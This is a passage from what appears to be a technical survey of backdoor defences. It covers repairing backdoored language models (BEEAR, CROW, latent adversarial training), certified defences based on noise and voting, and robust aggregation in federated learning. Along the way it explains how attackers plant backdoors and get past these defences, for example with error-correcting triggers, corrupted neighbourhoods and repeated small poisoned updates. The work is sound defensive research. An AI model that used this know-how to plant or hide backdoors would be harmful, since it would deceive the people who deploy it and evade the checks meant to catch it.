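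Latent adversarial training alternates between finding such changes and training the model to behave well despite them. Let $f$ be the layers before the change and $g$ the layers after it. The version that Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) tested in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* minimises

$$\min_\theta\;\sum_i\;\max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon}\;\ell\bigl(g(f(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\bigr),$$

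where $\theta$ are the weights, $x_i$ is a prompt, $y_i$ a good answer and $\delta_i$ the change to the activations. I-BAU works similarly on images but uses one change to the pixels for all of them.

Casper and colleagues planted eight backdoors in Llama-2-7B-chat and then trained it on clean examples from one of two datasets, while changing either the activations in layer 4 or the input embeddings, which are the numbers that represent the words before the first layer. With one dataset, changing the activations removed the backdoors better. With the other, changing the embeddings worked better, although the backdoors were the same. Some settings strengthened the backdoors.

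Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, gave the search a target. Instead of any change that makes the good answer less likely, it looks for one that makes a particular bad answer $\tilde y_i$ more likely:

$$\delta_i=\underset{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}{\arg\min}\;\ell\bigl(g(f(x_i)+\delta),\,\tilde y_i\bigr).$$

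The defender needs a rough idea of what the backdoor does but not the attacker's actual outputs. Sheshadri and colleagues tested the method on five models whose backdoors, planted through RLHF, made them comply with harmful requests. They took examples of bad answers from a separate collection of harmful text. They changed the activations in four layers and trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which teaches a model to prefer the better of two answers.

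A separate model scored the answers for safety, with higher scores for safer answers. For one backdoor, DPO alone raised the score on triggered prompts from −10.1 to −4.3, and adding latent adversarial training raised it to 2.5. For another, the score rose from −4.6 to −4.3 with DPO alone and to 0.0 with both. Adding latent adversarial training lowered performance on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, by less than one percentage point compared with DPO alone.

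Sheshadri and colleagues overstate their result when they suggest that their method solves the problem posed by *Sleeper Agents*. Without the trigger, the same two repaired models scored 4.0 and 3.9, so the trigger still made their answers considerably worse. The method is also sensitive to the choice of data, layers and size of change, and they tested it only on models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

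### One shared shift in the embeddings

BEEAR, the method of Zeng and colleagues, looks for a single change that has the same effect on every prompt. In several models with different backdoors, they observed that the trigger moved the activations of the ninth layer, which they call embeddings, in roughly the same direction whatever the prompt was. BEEAR therefore repeats two steps:

1. Find one shift $\delta$ that, when added to the embeddings of any harmful request, makes the model start to comply.
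2. Train the model to refuse these requests despite the shift, while also training it on ordinary conversations to keep it useful.

With $F(x,\delta)$ as the model's output after the shift, the first step minimises

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Bigl[\ell\bigl(F(x_i,\delta),y_i^{\text{bad}}\bigr)-\ell\bigl(F(x_i,\delta),y_i^{\text{safe}}\bigr)\Bigr].$$

For most models, the bad answer was just the word "Sure" and the safe one was a refusal. Zeng and colleagues added the shift to the last five tokens of the prompt. They used 400 harmful requests and 300 ordinary conversations. They stopped when the MT-Bench score leveled off, because a defender can't measure the attack success rate.

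They tested eight backdoored models with about 7 billion parameters each. In four versions of Llama-2 with short triggers, the repair reduced the attack success rate from 85–91% to 5–9%. In a fifth version, with a 60-token trigger, the rate fell from 83% to zero. For two of the RLHF backdoors that Sheshadri and colleagues also tested, it fell from 99% to 0.8% and from 95% to 2.5%. The repairs for which they reported a time took about six minutes each.

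The eighth model had a copy of the insecure-code backdoor from *Sleeper Agents*. It wrote unsafe code on 8 of 17 triggered tasks before the repair and on none afterwards. But with only 17 tasks, the true rate after the repair could be as high as 16%. This was also an easier test for the defender, because the examples of bad output came from the same collection of unsafe code that the attacker used.

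Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that BEEAR may do little if the defender assumes the wrong kind of misbehaviour. For example, a defender who trains against harmful advice might fail to remove a backdoor that inserts particular web addresses. An attacker might also evade BEEAR by making the trigger move different prompts in different directions, though Zeng and colleagues did not test this.

The BEEAR paper proposes applying its method to every model before release, whether or not anyone suspects a backdoor. MT-Bench scores rose in all eight models after the repair, which seems to support this, but planting the backdoors had damaged some of those models. One scored 3.6 before the repair and 4.2 after it, while the original Llama-2 model can reach 6.4. Part of the rise may therefore be recovery from the attack, which a clean model would not need.

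### Penalising abrupt changes between layers

CROW does not require the defender to guess what the backdoor does. Min, Pham and colleagues observed that activations usually change gradually from one layer to the next, but that a trigger causes abrupt changes in a backdoored model. If $H_t^{(l)}$ are the activations for token $t$ after layer $l$, they measure the change at that layer by

$$L_{\text{cons}}^{(l)}=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Bigl(1-\cos\bigl(H_t^{(l)},H_t^{(l-1)}\bigr)\Bigr).$$

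The cosine is 1 if the activations point in the same direction after both layers, so a smooth transition gives a value near zero. For each batch of clean examples, CROW

1. averages this measure over the layers and computes its gradient with respect to the input embeddings,
2. moves every number in the embeddings by a small amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that makes the transitions less smooth, and
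3. updates the weights to lower $L_{\text{LM}}+\alpha L_{\text{cons}}^{\text{adv}}$, where $L_{\text{LM}}$ is the ordinary loss on the clean text and $L_{\text{cons}}^{\text{adv}}$ is the measure after the move.

A trigger also changes the input embeddings, so CROW is intended to stop the model from amplifying the trigger's effect from layer to layer. It needed only 100 clean examples and less than four minutes on one graphics processor. Each cell in the table gives the attack success rate and then the MT-Bench score, both averaged over five attacks.

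| Model and planted behaviour | No repair | Fine-tuning | CROW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, slanted opinions | 33.2% / 2.5 | 10.2% / 5.3 | 0.5% / 3.8 |
| Llama-2-7B, refusals | 84.1% / 4.4 | 66.4% / 4.6 | 4.7% / 4.2 |
| Llama-2-13B, slanted opinions | 57.2% / 2.7 | 30.3% / 5.5 | 2.1% / 4.6 |
| Llama-2-13B, refusals | 90.1% / 5.0 | 63.0% / 4.8 | 7.0% / 4.6 |
| Mistral-7B, slanted opinions | 53.3% / 3.4 | 42.5% / 5.3 | 1.8% / 3.9 |
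| Mistral-7B, refusals | 85.3% / 5.2 | 78.4% / 5.1 | 1.7% / 4.5 |

(The paper gives 92.1% for Llama-2-7B refusals without repair, but its five rates average 84.1%.) CROW removed far more of the backdoors than fine-tuning did, but the models it repaired were less helpful in every row. On CodeLlama-7B, it also lowered the attack's success rate from 63% to 0.9% for a backdoor that inserted a line into Python code.

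Min, Pham and colleagues write that CROW consistently lowers the attack success rate below 5%, but their own results contradict this. One refusal backdoor still worked 19.6% of the time on Llama-2-7B, and another worked 25% of the time on Llama-2-13B. Raising $\alpha$ by 1 reduced the 19.6% to less than 3%, but a defender without the trigger wouldn't know that a higher value was necessary. Setting $\alpha$ very high as a precaution makes the model less helpful. On CodeLlama-7B, raising it from 5.5 to 11 lowered the MT-Bench score from 3.95 to 3.23. The researchers also did not test whether an attacker who knows about CROW could train the backdoor to cause smaller changes between layers.

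### Removing one backdoor to weaken another

These tests of latent adversarial training, BEEAR and CROW all used language models from 2023 with at most 13 billion parameters. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026), the defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to respond normally to that trigger. The method relies on the observation that different backdoors for the same task can change a model's activations in very similar ways, so removing the dummy backdoor may also suppress the unknown one.

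The defender again has to guess what the attacker wanted, because the similarity is between backdoors for the same task. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) examines how far the removal of one backdoor carries over to others. It uses eight backdoors in four pairs. One pair switches to French or German, for example, and another writes in upper or lower case. The researchers remove one backdoor at a time and measure how often the other seven still work and how much their triggers still change the activations.

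### Poisoned data in federated instruction tuning

Organisations that don't want to share their data can fine-tune a language model together by federated averaging. This is called federated instruction tuning when the data are instructions and answers. Each organisation usually trains only a small set of added weights, known as a LoRA module, and sends those to the server.

*ProtegoFed* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) considers a case in which the server and all the clients are honest, but malicious users have contributed poisoned examples to the clients' data. A server that looks for unusual client updates may find none, because every client's data are poisoned. In the paper's experiments, the backdoor began to appear when about 2% of each client's examples were poisoned and was strong at about 10%.

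ProtegoFed filters the data once, before training starts. It relies on evidence that networks learn a backdoor's simple rule, which gives many different inputs the same output, faster than they learn ordinary answers. This difference shows up in the gradients when a cosine transform splits them into low and high frequencies. The procedure is as follows:

1. Each client computes the gradient for every training example in one part of the LoRA module, transforms it into frequencies and groups similar examples into clusters.
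2. Each client sends the server the average of its largest cluster, but no individual examples.
3. The server clusters these averages, so that a few clients with mostly poisoned data don't distort the result, and sends back the average of the largest group.
4. Each client adds this point to its own data, clusters again and keeps only the examples in the same cluster as the point.

Zhao and colleagues tested four attacks on four sets of questions, using 25 clients, each with 10% of its examples poisoned. ProtegoFed found between 92% and 100% of the poisoned examples, and the attack success rate was zero in all 16 tests. Accuracy on clean questions was never more than one percentage point lower than with no defence. In the hardest test, about a quarter of the examples ProtegoFed discarded were clean. FreqFed, which filters client updates instead of examples, left the attack success rate above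 90% in 13 of the 16 tests.

Unlike BEEAR and CROW, ProtegoFed has to identify the poisoned examples, so it fails if their gradients are similar to those of clean examples. All four attacks added the same sentence to every triggered answer, which probably makes the poisoned examples' gradients easy to group. A backdoor that produces a different harmful answer to each question could be harder to find. ProtegoFed's third step also assumes that clean examples form the largest cluster on most clients.

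## Neutralising triggers by noise and by voting

Only experiments support the repairs described so far. Two other methods come with a certificate, a proof that no attack up to a stated size can change a prediction. One adds noise to the inputs of a finished model, and the other takes a vote among many separately trained models. Neither method requires the defender to decide whether a model has a backdoor.

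### Adding noise to the input

Randomised smoothing replaces a classifier's answer on an input with its commonest answer on noisy copies of that input. If $f$ is the classifier and $\varepsilon$ is random noise, drawn separately for each number in the input from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the smoothed classifier is

$$g(x)=\underset{c}{\arg\max}\;\Pr[f(x+\varepsilon)=c].$$

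Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how stable this answer is. Suppose $f$ gives the same label on a share $p$ of the noisy copies, where $p$ is more than one half. Then $g$ gives that label to every input whose distance from $x$ is less than

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

Here $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most $t$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse. With $\sigma=0.5$ and $p=0.9$, $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is 1.28, so $R$ is about 0.64. When there are more than two classes, the radius also depends on the runner-up's share $p_B$:

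$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\bigl(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\bigr).$$

If the leading label has 90% and the runner-up only 5%, $R$ rises to 0.73.

The proof considers the classifier that would be easiest to fool. Moving the input by $\delta$ moves the cloud of noisy copies by $\delta$. Among classifiers that give the label to a share $p$ of the original cloud, the one that loses most of that share has a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$. Its share falls to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\|\delta\|/\sigma)$, which stays above one half as long as $\|\delta\|<\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$. In the example, moving the input by 0.5 reduces the share from 90% to 61% at worst. Nobody can prove a larger radius from $p$ and $\sigma$ alone, because the flat-boundary classifier changes its answer beyond $R$.

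The theorem assumes nothing about $f$, so it holds even if Snoogle trained the classifier, and the bank only needs to query it. However, the bank has to estimate $p$ from a limited number of queries, which leaves a small chance that the certificate is wrong and limits the radius it can certify. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same label, the bank can be 99.9% confident that $p$ is at least 0.993. With $\sigma=0.5$, that gives a radius of 1.23.

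The radius is only useful if the classifier stays accurate on noisy inputs. Cohen and colleagues measured certified accuracy on ImageNet, meaning the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least the stated size.

| Noise $\sigma$ | Accuracy without an attack | Radius | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 1.0 | 37% |
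| 0.50 | 57% | 2.0 | 19% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 3.0 | 12% |

These distances are small compared with the changes many triggers make. If colour values run from 0 to 1, a white 3-by-3-pixel patch on a black background changes 27 values by 1 each, a distance of $\sqrt{27}$, or about 5.2.

### Using noise against a backdoor of known size

Suppose one of Snoogle's customers adds a trigger to an application, changing it from $x$ to $x'$. The bank sees only $x'$, but it can use the radius around $x'$ because distance is the same in both directions. If that radius is larger than the change, the smoothed classifier would have given $x$ the same answer, so the trigger did not change the answer. To use this argument, the bank has to know an upper limit on the size of the trigger.

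Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for models that output a score between −1 and 1. The bank averages the model's score $h$ over noisy copies to get $\tilde h(x)$, which satisfies

$$|\tilde h(x)-\tilde h(x')|\le\frac{e\sqrt2}{\sigma}\,\|x-x'\|.$$

If the trigger moves inputs by at most 0.1, noise with $\sigma=1.54$ keeps the score from changing by more than 0.25. This value of $\sigma$ comes from the constant $e\sqrt2\approx3.8$, which is larger than necessary. Calculating the overlap between the two clouds of noisy copies reduces it to $\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx0.8$, so $\sigma=0.32$ is enough.

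Averaging can also make correct scores less accurate. Goldwasser and colleagues assume that the inputs are spread evenly over some region and that the true score changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. The average error then rises by at most $2L\sigma\sqrt d$ for an input of $d$ numbers. With $d=10{,}000$ and $\sigma=0.32$, this bound is $64L$, so it guarantees an added error below 0.1 only if the true score changes by less than 0.0016 per unit. Real data may not meet these conditions. Smoothing still limits how much the model's score can change, so the bank can apply the noise and measure the smoothed model's accuracy on its own clean data.

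The number of queries needed to estimate the averaged score doesn't depend on the size of the model or the input. About 2,000 queries give an estimate within 0.1 with 99.99% probability, and about 200,000 give one within 0.01.

### Larger triggers and corrupted neighbourhoods

An attacker who expects the bank to add noise can plan for a larger trigger. The basic signature backdoor is fragile, because changing a single bit of a signature normally makes it invalid. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that the attacker can protect the signature with an error-correcting code, which adds enough redundancy to recover a message partly damaged by noise. The backdoor then survives as long as the trigger can change the input by much more than $\sigma$. The bank could add more noise, but enough noise makes any classifier useless. The defence therefore works best when people or other software would notice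 a large change to the input. It does little against semantic backdoors, which work without anyone altering the input.

Another attack defeats smoothing without changing the input. Alam and Saalmann (2026), in *Backdoors in ML*, a set of MIT lecture notes, describe a trainer who corrupts the model on the whole neighbourhood of a chosen input. For example, Snoogle could train the classifier to approve one customer's application along with 95% of its noisy copies. The smoothed classifier would approve it too, and with $\sigma=0.5$ the theorem would certify that approval to a radius of 0.82. The certificate would be valid even if the approval were wrong, because it guarantees only that nearby inputs get the same answer. The bank's accuracy test would probably not reveal the problem. Querying the model at random points far from the input can avoid this weakness, but only when the correct answers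 have a suitable mathematical structure.

### Voting among models trained on separate data

A bank that trains its own classifier doesn't have to trust Snoogle, but some of its data may still come from an attacker. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, limit the influence of each training example as follows:

1. A fixed rule, called a hash function, assigns every training example to one of $k$ parts.
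2. The defender trains a separate classifier on each part.
3. The classifiers vote on each new input, and the label with the most votes wins.

For images, the rule can be as simple as adding up the pixel values and taking the remainder after division by $k$. The rule must depend only on the example itself, so that an attacker can't move other examples to different parts by adding new ones. Training must also be repeatable, so Levine and Feizi sort each part's examples and fix the random numbers. A part that the attacker hasn't touched then always produces the same classifier.

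One inserted or deleted example affects one part and therefore one voter. At worst, that voter switches from the winner to the runner-up, which reduces the winner's lead by two. If label $c$ wins with $n_c$ votes, the number of insertions and deletions that cannot change the result is at least

$$\rho(x)=\left\lfloor\frac{n_c-\max_{c'\ne c}\bigl(n_{c'}+\mathbf 1[c'<c]\bigr)}{2}\right\rfloor.$$

The term $\mathbf 1[c'<c]$ accounts for ties, which go to the label with the lower number. Suppose 1,001 voters split 701 to 300. The lead is 401, so the certificate covers 200 changes. After 200 voters switch, the count is 501 to 500, and one more switch would reverse the result.

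Altering an example counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion, because the hash function may assign the new version to a different part. The certificate for 200 changes therefore covers an attacker who adds 200 poisoned images, or one who puts the trigger on 100 existing images.

The certificate guarantees that the vote gives the same answer it would have given without the poisoned examples, whether or not the input contains a trigger and whatever the trigger's size or form. That answer can still be wrong. If sunglasses hide so much of a face that a clean model would misidentify it, the vote may misidentify it too.

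Levine and Feizi tested the method on digits (MNIST), CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs. The median certificate in the table is the largest number of insertions and deletions for which the vote is certifiably correct on half of the test images. The training times are totals for one graphics processor, though the voters can train in parallel.

| Images | Voters | Accuracy of one voter | Accuracy of the vote | Median certificate | Training time |
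|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 | 6.6 hours |
| Digits | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 | 13.5 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 | 1.2 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 | 2.4 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none | 5.0 hours |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 | 2.2 hours |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 | 2.7 hours |

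Adding voters can make the vote withstand more poisoned examples, but each voter then trains on less data. With 1,000 voters on CIFAR-10, each trains on only about 50 images. The best median certificate on CIFAR-10 covers nine insertions, which is far too few to rule out known attacks such as *Narcissus*, which would need only 25 images at its published poison rate. The certificate for digits is much more useful because it covers 509 insertions, or 0.85% of the training set.

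Voting would also take a lot of compute for language models. $k$ voters can certify at most $k/2$ changes, so covering the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used to plant their backdoor would take at least 500 separately trained models, even if they all agreed.

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a task takes $n$ clean examples to learn, a training set of $N$ examples can tolerate only on the order of $N/n$ poisoned ones. If this is true, no defence can beat voting by more than a constant factor, provided that the voters learn from as few examples as possible. CIFAR-10 would then have small certificates mainly because its classes are hard to learn from a few images.

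### Stronger certificates against wrong labels

The certificates are much stronger if the attacker can change only labels, because every voter can then learn what the images look like from the whole training set and use the labels from just its own part. With 1,000 voters on CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi reached 89.0% accuracy and a median certificate of 392 changed labels.

This version does not cover an attacker who also adds a trigger to the images, but it could cover some semantic backdoors, because the attacker can plant these by relabelling existing photographs. For example, relabelling every CIFAR-10 photograph of a car with a racing stripe would be well within the median certificate, though the vote may be closer on unusual cars than on typical images.

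The standard certificate assumes that one wrong label can change a voter's answer. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) instead uses information about each voter to calculate tighter certificates. When the voters resist wrong labels, a few large parts can give stronger guarantees than many small ones. But the exact calculation applies only to sufficiently wide networks.

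### Adding noise to the training set

*RAB* (Weber, Xu and colleagues, 2020) combines noise with voting. The defender makes many copies of the training set, adds different noise to the images in each copy, trains a classifier on each and lets the classifiers vote. The defender also adds noise to test images, using a fixed pattern for each classifier, because a classifier trained on noisy images does poorly on clean ones.

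The smoothing theorem then applies to the whole training set as if it were one very large input. If the attacker adds the same pattern $\delta$ to $r$ training images, the certificate holds when

$$\|\delta\|<\frac{\sigma}{2\sqrt r}\bigl(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\bigr),$$

where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are now the two leading labels' shares of the vote. With two classes, $\sigma=0.5$ and $p_A=0.9$, the right side is $0.64/\sqrt r$. A trigger of length 0.1 is then covered in up to 41 training images, but a trigger of length 1 isn't covered even in one.

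The certificate guarantees that adding the pattern to the training images did not change the prediction. Any wrong labels remain in the training set, and Weber and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't protect against an attack that only changes labels.

They tested triggers of length 0.1, which can mean changing one colour value by a tenth of its range. For digits and CIFAR-10, they trained 1,000 classifiers by fine-tuning pre-trained models on 0.1% of the data, or about 60 images for digits and 50 for CIFAR-10. For ImageNette (ten classes from ImageNet), they used 200 classifiers. Certified accuracy, measured only on triggered images that had fooled an undefended model, was 23% to 24% on digits, about 24% on CIFAR-10 and 9% to 16% on ImageNette. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points on digits and by 3 to 4 points on CIFAR-10.

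The vote correctly classified about 43% of these triggered CIFAR-10 images and 40% to 41% of the digits, more than the certificates could prove. Activation clustering, which offers no guarantee, did worse on CIFAR-10 but reached 57% to 64% on the digits. Levine and Feizi also criticise how little change RAB can certify. For a training set of 13,007 images of ones and sevens, the largest reported certificate covered a total change equivalent to two pixels across the whole set.

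Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, reduce this problem by combining noise with bagging, which trains each classifier on a small random sample of the data. Suppose an attacker poisons 2% of the ones and sevens, or 260 images. Every RAB classifier trains on all 260, but a random sample of 50 images contains only one on average. The noise has to grow with the square root of the number of poisoned images a classifier trains on, so sampling cuts the required noise by a factor of about 16.

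Their certificate has separate limits for the number of poisoned examples, the size of the change to each, changes to labels and the size of the trigger on the test image. It can therefore cover a complete backdoor attack, in which the attacker alters both the training set and the input. With changes of length up to 1 and correct labels, certified accuracy on the ones and sevens was over 45% when 2% of the training set was poisoned. RAB's certified accuracy had already dropped to zero or nearly zero at lower poison rates.

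However, 45% is weak for a task with two classes. A classifier that always answered "1" would be right about half the time, and no amount of poison or noise could change its answer. The certificates also take a lot of computation, since Rose and Oprea trained 10,000 classifiers for digits and 1,000 for CIFAR-10. Limiting the size of each change helped much less when the limit was higher. In tests on all ten digits without a trigger at test time, the certificates for changes of length 2 were nearly the same as those with no limit on size. Adding noise to the labels improved on bagging alone only in tasks with two classes.

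### Poisoned data and dishonest trainers

Voting, RAB and the method of Rose and Oprea protect against poisoned data, but they all assume that the trainer follows the procedure. If Snoogle trains the voters, it can plant the same backdoor in all 1,001 of them, and a unanimous vote would then certify the attacker's answer. Smoothing at prediction time is the only one of these methods that the bank can apply to a finished classifier from Snoogle, and it covers only small triggers. (In federated learning, similar certificates can limit the effect of dishonest clients rather than poisoned examples.)

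A bank that holds the training data could still check some of the voters, because Levine and Feizi's training is repeatable. To reverse a vote of 701 to 300, Snoogle would have to corrupt at least 201 voters. If the bank retrained 20 voters chosen at random and compared their weights with Snoogle's, it would have about a 99% chance of finding at least one corrupted voter. Reversing a closer vote takes fewer corrupted voters, which the bank would be more likely to miss. The check works only if the bank's computers can reproduce Snoogle's training exactly.

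## Limiting every client's influence in federated learning

In federated learning, a server that suspects a backdoor can inspect only the clients' updates, and secure aggregation hides each individual update. In the usual protocol, each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose three clients want to change a weight by 0.02, −0.01 and 3.00. If the first and second share the number 7, the first and third share 4, and the second and third share 9, they send 11.02, 1.99 and −10.00. The random numbers cancel in the sum, which is 3.01. The server can tell that the sum is large but not which client is responsible.

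Lian and colleagues point out that most server-side filters rely on information that secure aggregation removes. Even without secure aggregation, filters can mistake honest clients for attackers. If most users of a keyboard app write English and a few write Welsh, the Welsh speakers' updates will be unusual too. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2020) argue in *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* that such differences between clients' data make attackers harder to detect. One response is to limit every client's influence without trying to identify the malicious ones.

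### Clipping updates and adding noise

The simplest limit is on the size of an update. If an update $u$ is longer than $S$, the server shrinks it to that length before averaging:

$$u\leftarrow\frac{u}{\max(1,\|u\|/S)}.$$

The server then adds a little random noise to the average to disrupt whatever remains of the backdoor. According to *CRFL* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2021), Sun and colleagues showed in 2019 that this can weaken model replacement, the attack in which a client scales up its update to outweigh the others.

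In the earlier example with ten clients, the attacker wanted to raise a weight from 0.50 to 0.80 and submitted 3.50, an update of 3.0. Without clipping, that update raises the shared model's weight by 0.30. If the server clips the update to 0.3, the weight rises by only 0.03.

An attacker who takes part repeatedly can still move the model far enough to implant a backdoor. Suppose honest training removes 5% of the displacement in each round. An attacker who adds 0.03 every round passes 0.30 after 14 rounds, while one who adds 0.03 every tenth round never gets beyond about 0.07. Clipping therefore works only if malicious clients take part rarely enough for honest training to undo what they add. A lower limit would help, but it would also slow learning from honest clients whose contributions are unusual.

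Dao and colleagues found the same contrast when they compared attacks and defences. Clipping reduced the success rate of a single scaled attack on CIFAR-10 from 99.4% to zero. When 10% of the clients were malicious and attacked every time the server picked them over 300 rounds, clipping reduced the rate only from 58.2% to 48.9%. On FEMNIST, the handwriting dataset, the rate was slightly higher with clipping than without. Adding noise did not fix this in tests by Lian and colleagues, where four of 100 clients attacked. With noise that lowered clean accuracy by less than one point, the attack still succeeded 71.5% of the time on CIFAR-10.

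Clipping also conflicts with secure aggregation, which hides each client's update from the server, so the server can't shrink the ones that are too large. The server could ask clients to clip their own updates, but a malicious client would ignore the request unless the protocol made every client prove that its hidden update was within the limit.

### A certificate for the shared model

Xie and colleagues avoid this conflict by clipping the shared model itself. After combining the updates in round $t$, the server shrinks the new model's weight vector if it is longer than $\rho_t$, adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma_t$ to every weight and sends the result to the clients. This requires only the sum of the updates, so secure aggregation can stay on. When training ends, the server applies randomised smoothing to the weights instead of the input, by making 1,000 noisy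 copies of the final model and having them vote on each input.

The certificate guarantees that the vote gives the same answer it would have given if the attackers had trained honestly. The proof first bounds how far one poisoned round can move the shared model. Adding noise then makes the poisoned and clean models overlap, so many noisy models could have come from either. Honest training in later rounds can only increase this overlap. If the overlap is large enough given the winning label's lead, both models must give the same answer.

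For $k$ identical attackers, the certificate covers changes to each poisoned example of length up to

$$r=\frac{\sigma}{k\,a\,L}\sqrt{\frac{-\ln\bigl(1-(\sqrt{p_A}-\sqrt{p_B})^2\bigr)}{2\prod_{t>t_0}\bigl(2\Phi(\rho_t/\sigma_t)-1\bigr)}}.$$

Here $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the vote shares of the two leading labels, $t_0$ is the round of the attack, $\sigma$ is the noise in that round, and $L$ measures how strongly a change to an example can affect the gradient. The attacker's strength $a$ is the product of its weight in the average, its scaling factor, its number of local training steps, its learning rate and the poisoned share of its data.

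Suppose one attacker replaces the model after ten local steps with a learning rate of 0.01 and 30% poisoned data. With $\rho=2$, $\sigma=0.01$ and a vote of 70% to 10%, $r$ is about 0.04. That covers changing one pixel by 4% of its range, which is a much smaller change than the patches in most experiments make.

Xie and colleagues report that adding clients increases the radius, because each attacker then has less weight in the average, but they kept the scaling factor fixed. In full model replacement, the attacker scales its update by the inverse of its weight, so the scaling factor and the weight cancel in $a$, and adding clients doesn't increase the radius.

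The formula also seems to imply that the radius grows without limit as honest training continues, since every later round multiplies the denominator by a number below 1. It didn't grow in the experiments, which Xie and colleagues attribute to numerical problems, but more exact arithmetic would hardly have helped. Their classifier for ten digits has 7,850 weights, so even if the noise vector were as long as the weight vector, $\rho/\sigma$ would be about 89. The factor $2\Phi(89)-1$ is so close to 1 that the radius would barely grow over any realistic number of rounds, and enough noise to change that would overwhelm the weights.

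The theorem applies only if every attacker attacks once, all in the same round, and trains honestly afterwards, so it doesn't cover repeated small attacks, against which clipping did poorly. Xie and colleagues suggest applying the analysis to each attack in turn but did not test this. The theorem also requires a convex loss, which neural networks don't have, so all the experiments used logistic regression, on loan records and handwritten characters. The value of $L$ in those experiments accounts for changes to the inputs but not for wrong labels, although a typical backdoor attack uses both.

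Ensemble FL, published at the same time, assumes a limit on the number of malicious clients instead of on the size of their changes. It is closer to the voting methods for poisoned data and requires training hundreds of federated models.

### Medians, trimmed means and Krum

The server can also replace the average with a statistic that a few extreme values can't move far. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value for each weight. The trimmed mean discards a fixed number of the highest and lowest values for each weight and averages the rest. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. Krum scores each whole update by the sum of its squared distances to its nearest neighbours and uses the one with the lowest score as the new shared update. Multi-Krum averages several low-scoring updates.

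Suppose ten clients propose these changes to one weight:

$$-0.02,\;-0.01,\;0,\;0,\;0.01,\;0.01,\;0.02,\;0.28,\;0.30,\;3.00.$$

The last value is the attacker's. The clients that sent 0.28 and 0.30 are honest, perhaps the two Welsh speakers. The plain average is 0.36, compared with 0.07 for the nine honest clients alone. The median is 0.01, and so is the trimmed mean if the server discards three values at each end. If Krum allows for one attacker, it picks 0.02. All three methods neutralise the attacker, but they also ignore these two honest clients, so the shared model will learn little Welsh. Discarding only one value at each end gives 0.08 and keeps the minority's contribution. But an attacker who submits 0.30 instead of 3.00 would then also influence the result, and no rule based only on these numbers could distinguish that attacker from the honest client with the same value.

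The table shows the average attack success rate against such rules over the last 30 rounds of an attack, as measured by Dao and colleagues. The first four columns show repeated attacks like the one above. The last column shows an attack in which all the malicious clients sent scaled updates in one round. The edge-case attack uses rare natural inputs instead of an added trigger. RLR (robust learning rate) reverses the change to a weight if too few clients agree on the direction of that change.

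| Rule | CIFAR-10, patch | CIFAR-10, edge case | FEMNIST, patch | FEMNIST, edge case | CIFAR-10, one scaled attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 58.2% | 46.6% | 65.2% | 91.6% | 99.4% |
| Median | 59.5% | 50.7% | 26.4% | 88.5% | 49.8% |
| Trimmed mean | 82.6% | 57.3% | 85.6% | 93.0% | 0.8% |
| Geometric median | 81.0% | 54.0% | 99.4% | 96.5% | 23.3% |
| Krum | 5.1% | 32.5% | 0.2% | 96.5% | 75.8% |
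| RLR | 11.3% | 2.8% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The trimmed mean and geometric median did well against scaled updates but made the repeated attacks more successful. Dao and colleagues attribute this failure to the low share of poisoned data, which leaves malicious updates only slightly different from honest ones. That doesn't explain why the attacks succeeded more often than with no defence. With both rules, the CIFAR-10 patch backdoor also faded much sooner once the attack stopped, after 20 and 70 rounds instead of 263. Dao and colleagues also saw stronger attacks and faster fading when they raised the server's learning rate, so part of the difference may come from how much the model changes in each round.

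Krum was much better against repeated patch attacks, but it failed against the scaled patch attack on CIFAR-10, where the malicious updates were far from the honest ones but close to each other. Edge-case attacks on FEMNIST also succeeded 96.5% of the time against Krum, which contradicts Dao and colleagues' claim that it is reliable against repeated attacks. RLR has the best averages, but attack success rates varied widely during the tests, and every attack on CIFAR-10 reached 100% at some point.

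None of these rules stopped IBA, the attack that optimises its trigger against the current shared model. On CIFAR-10, it succeeded 61% of the time under RLR and 100% under all the others.

### Changing how clients train

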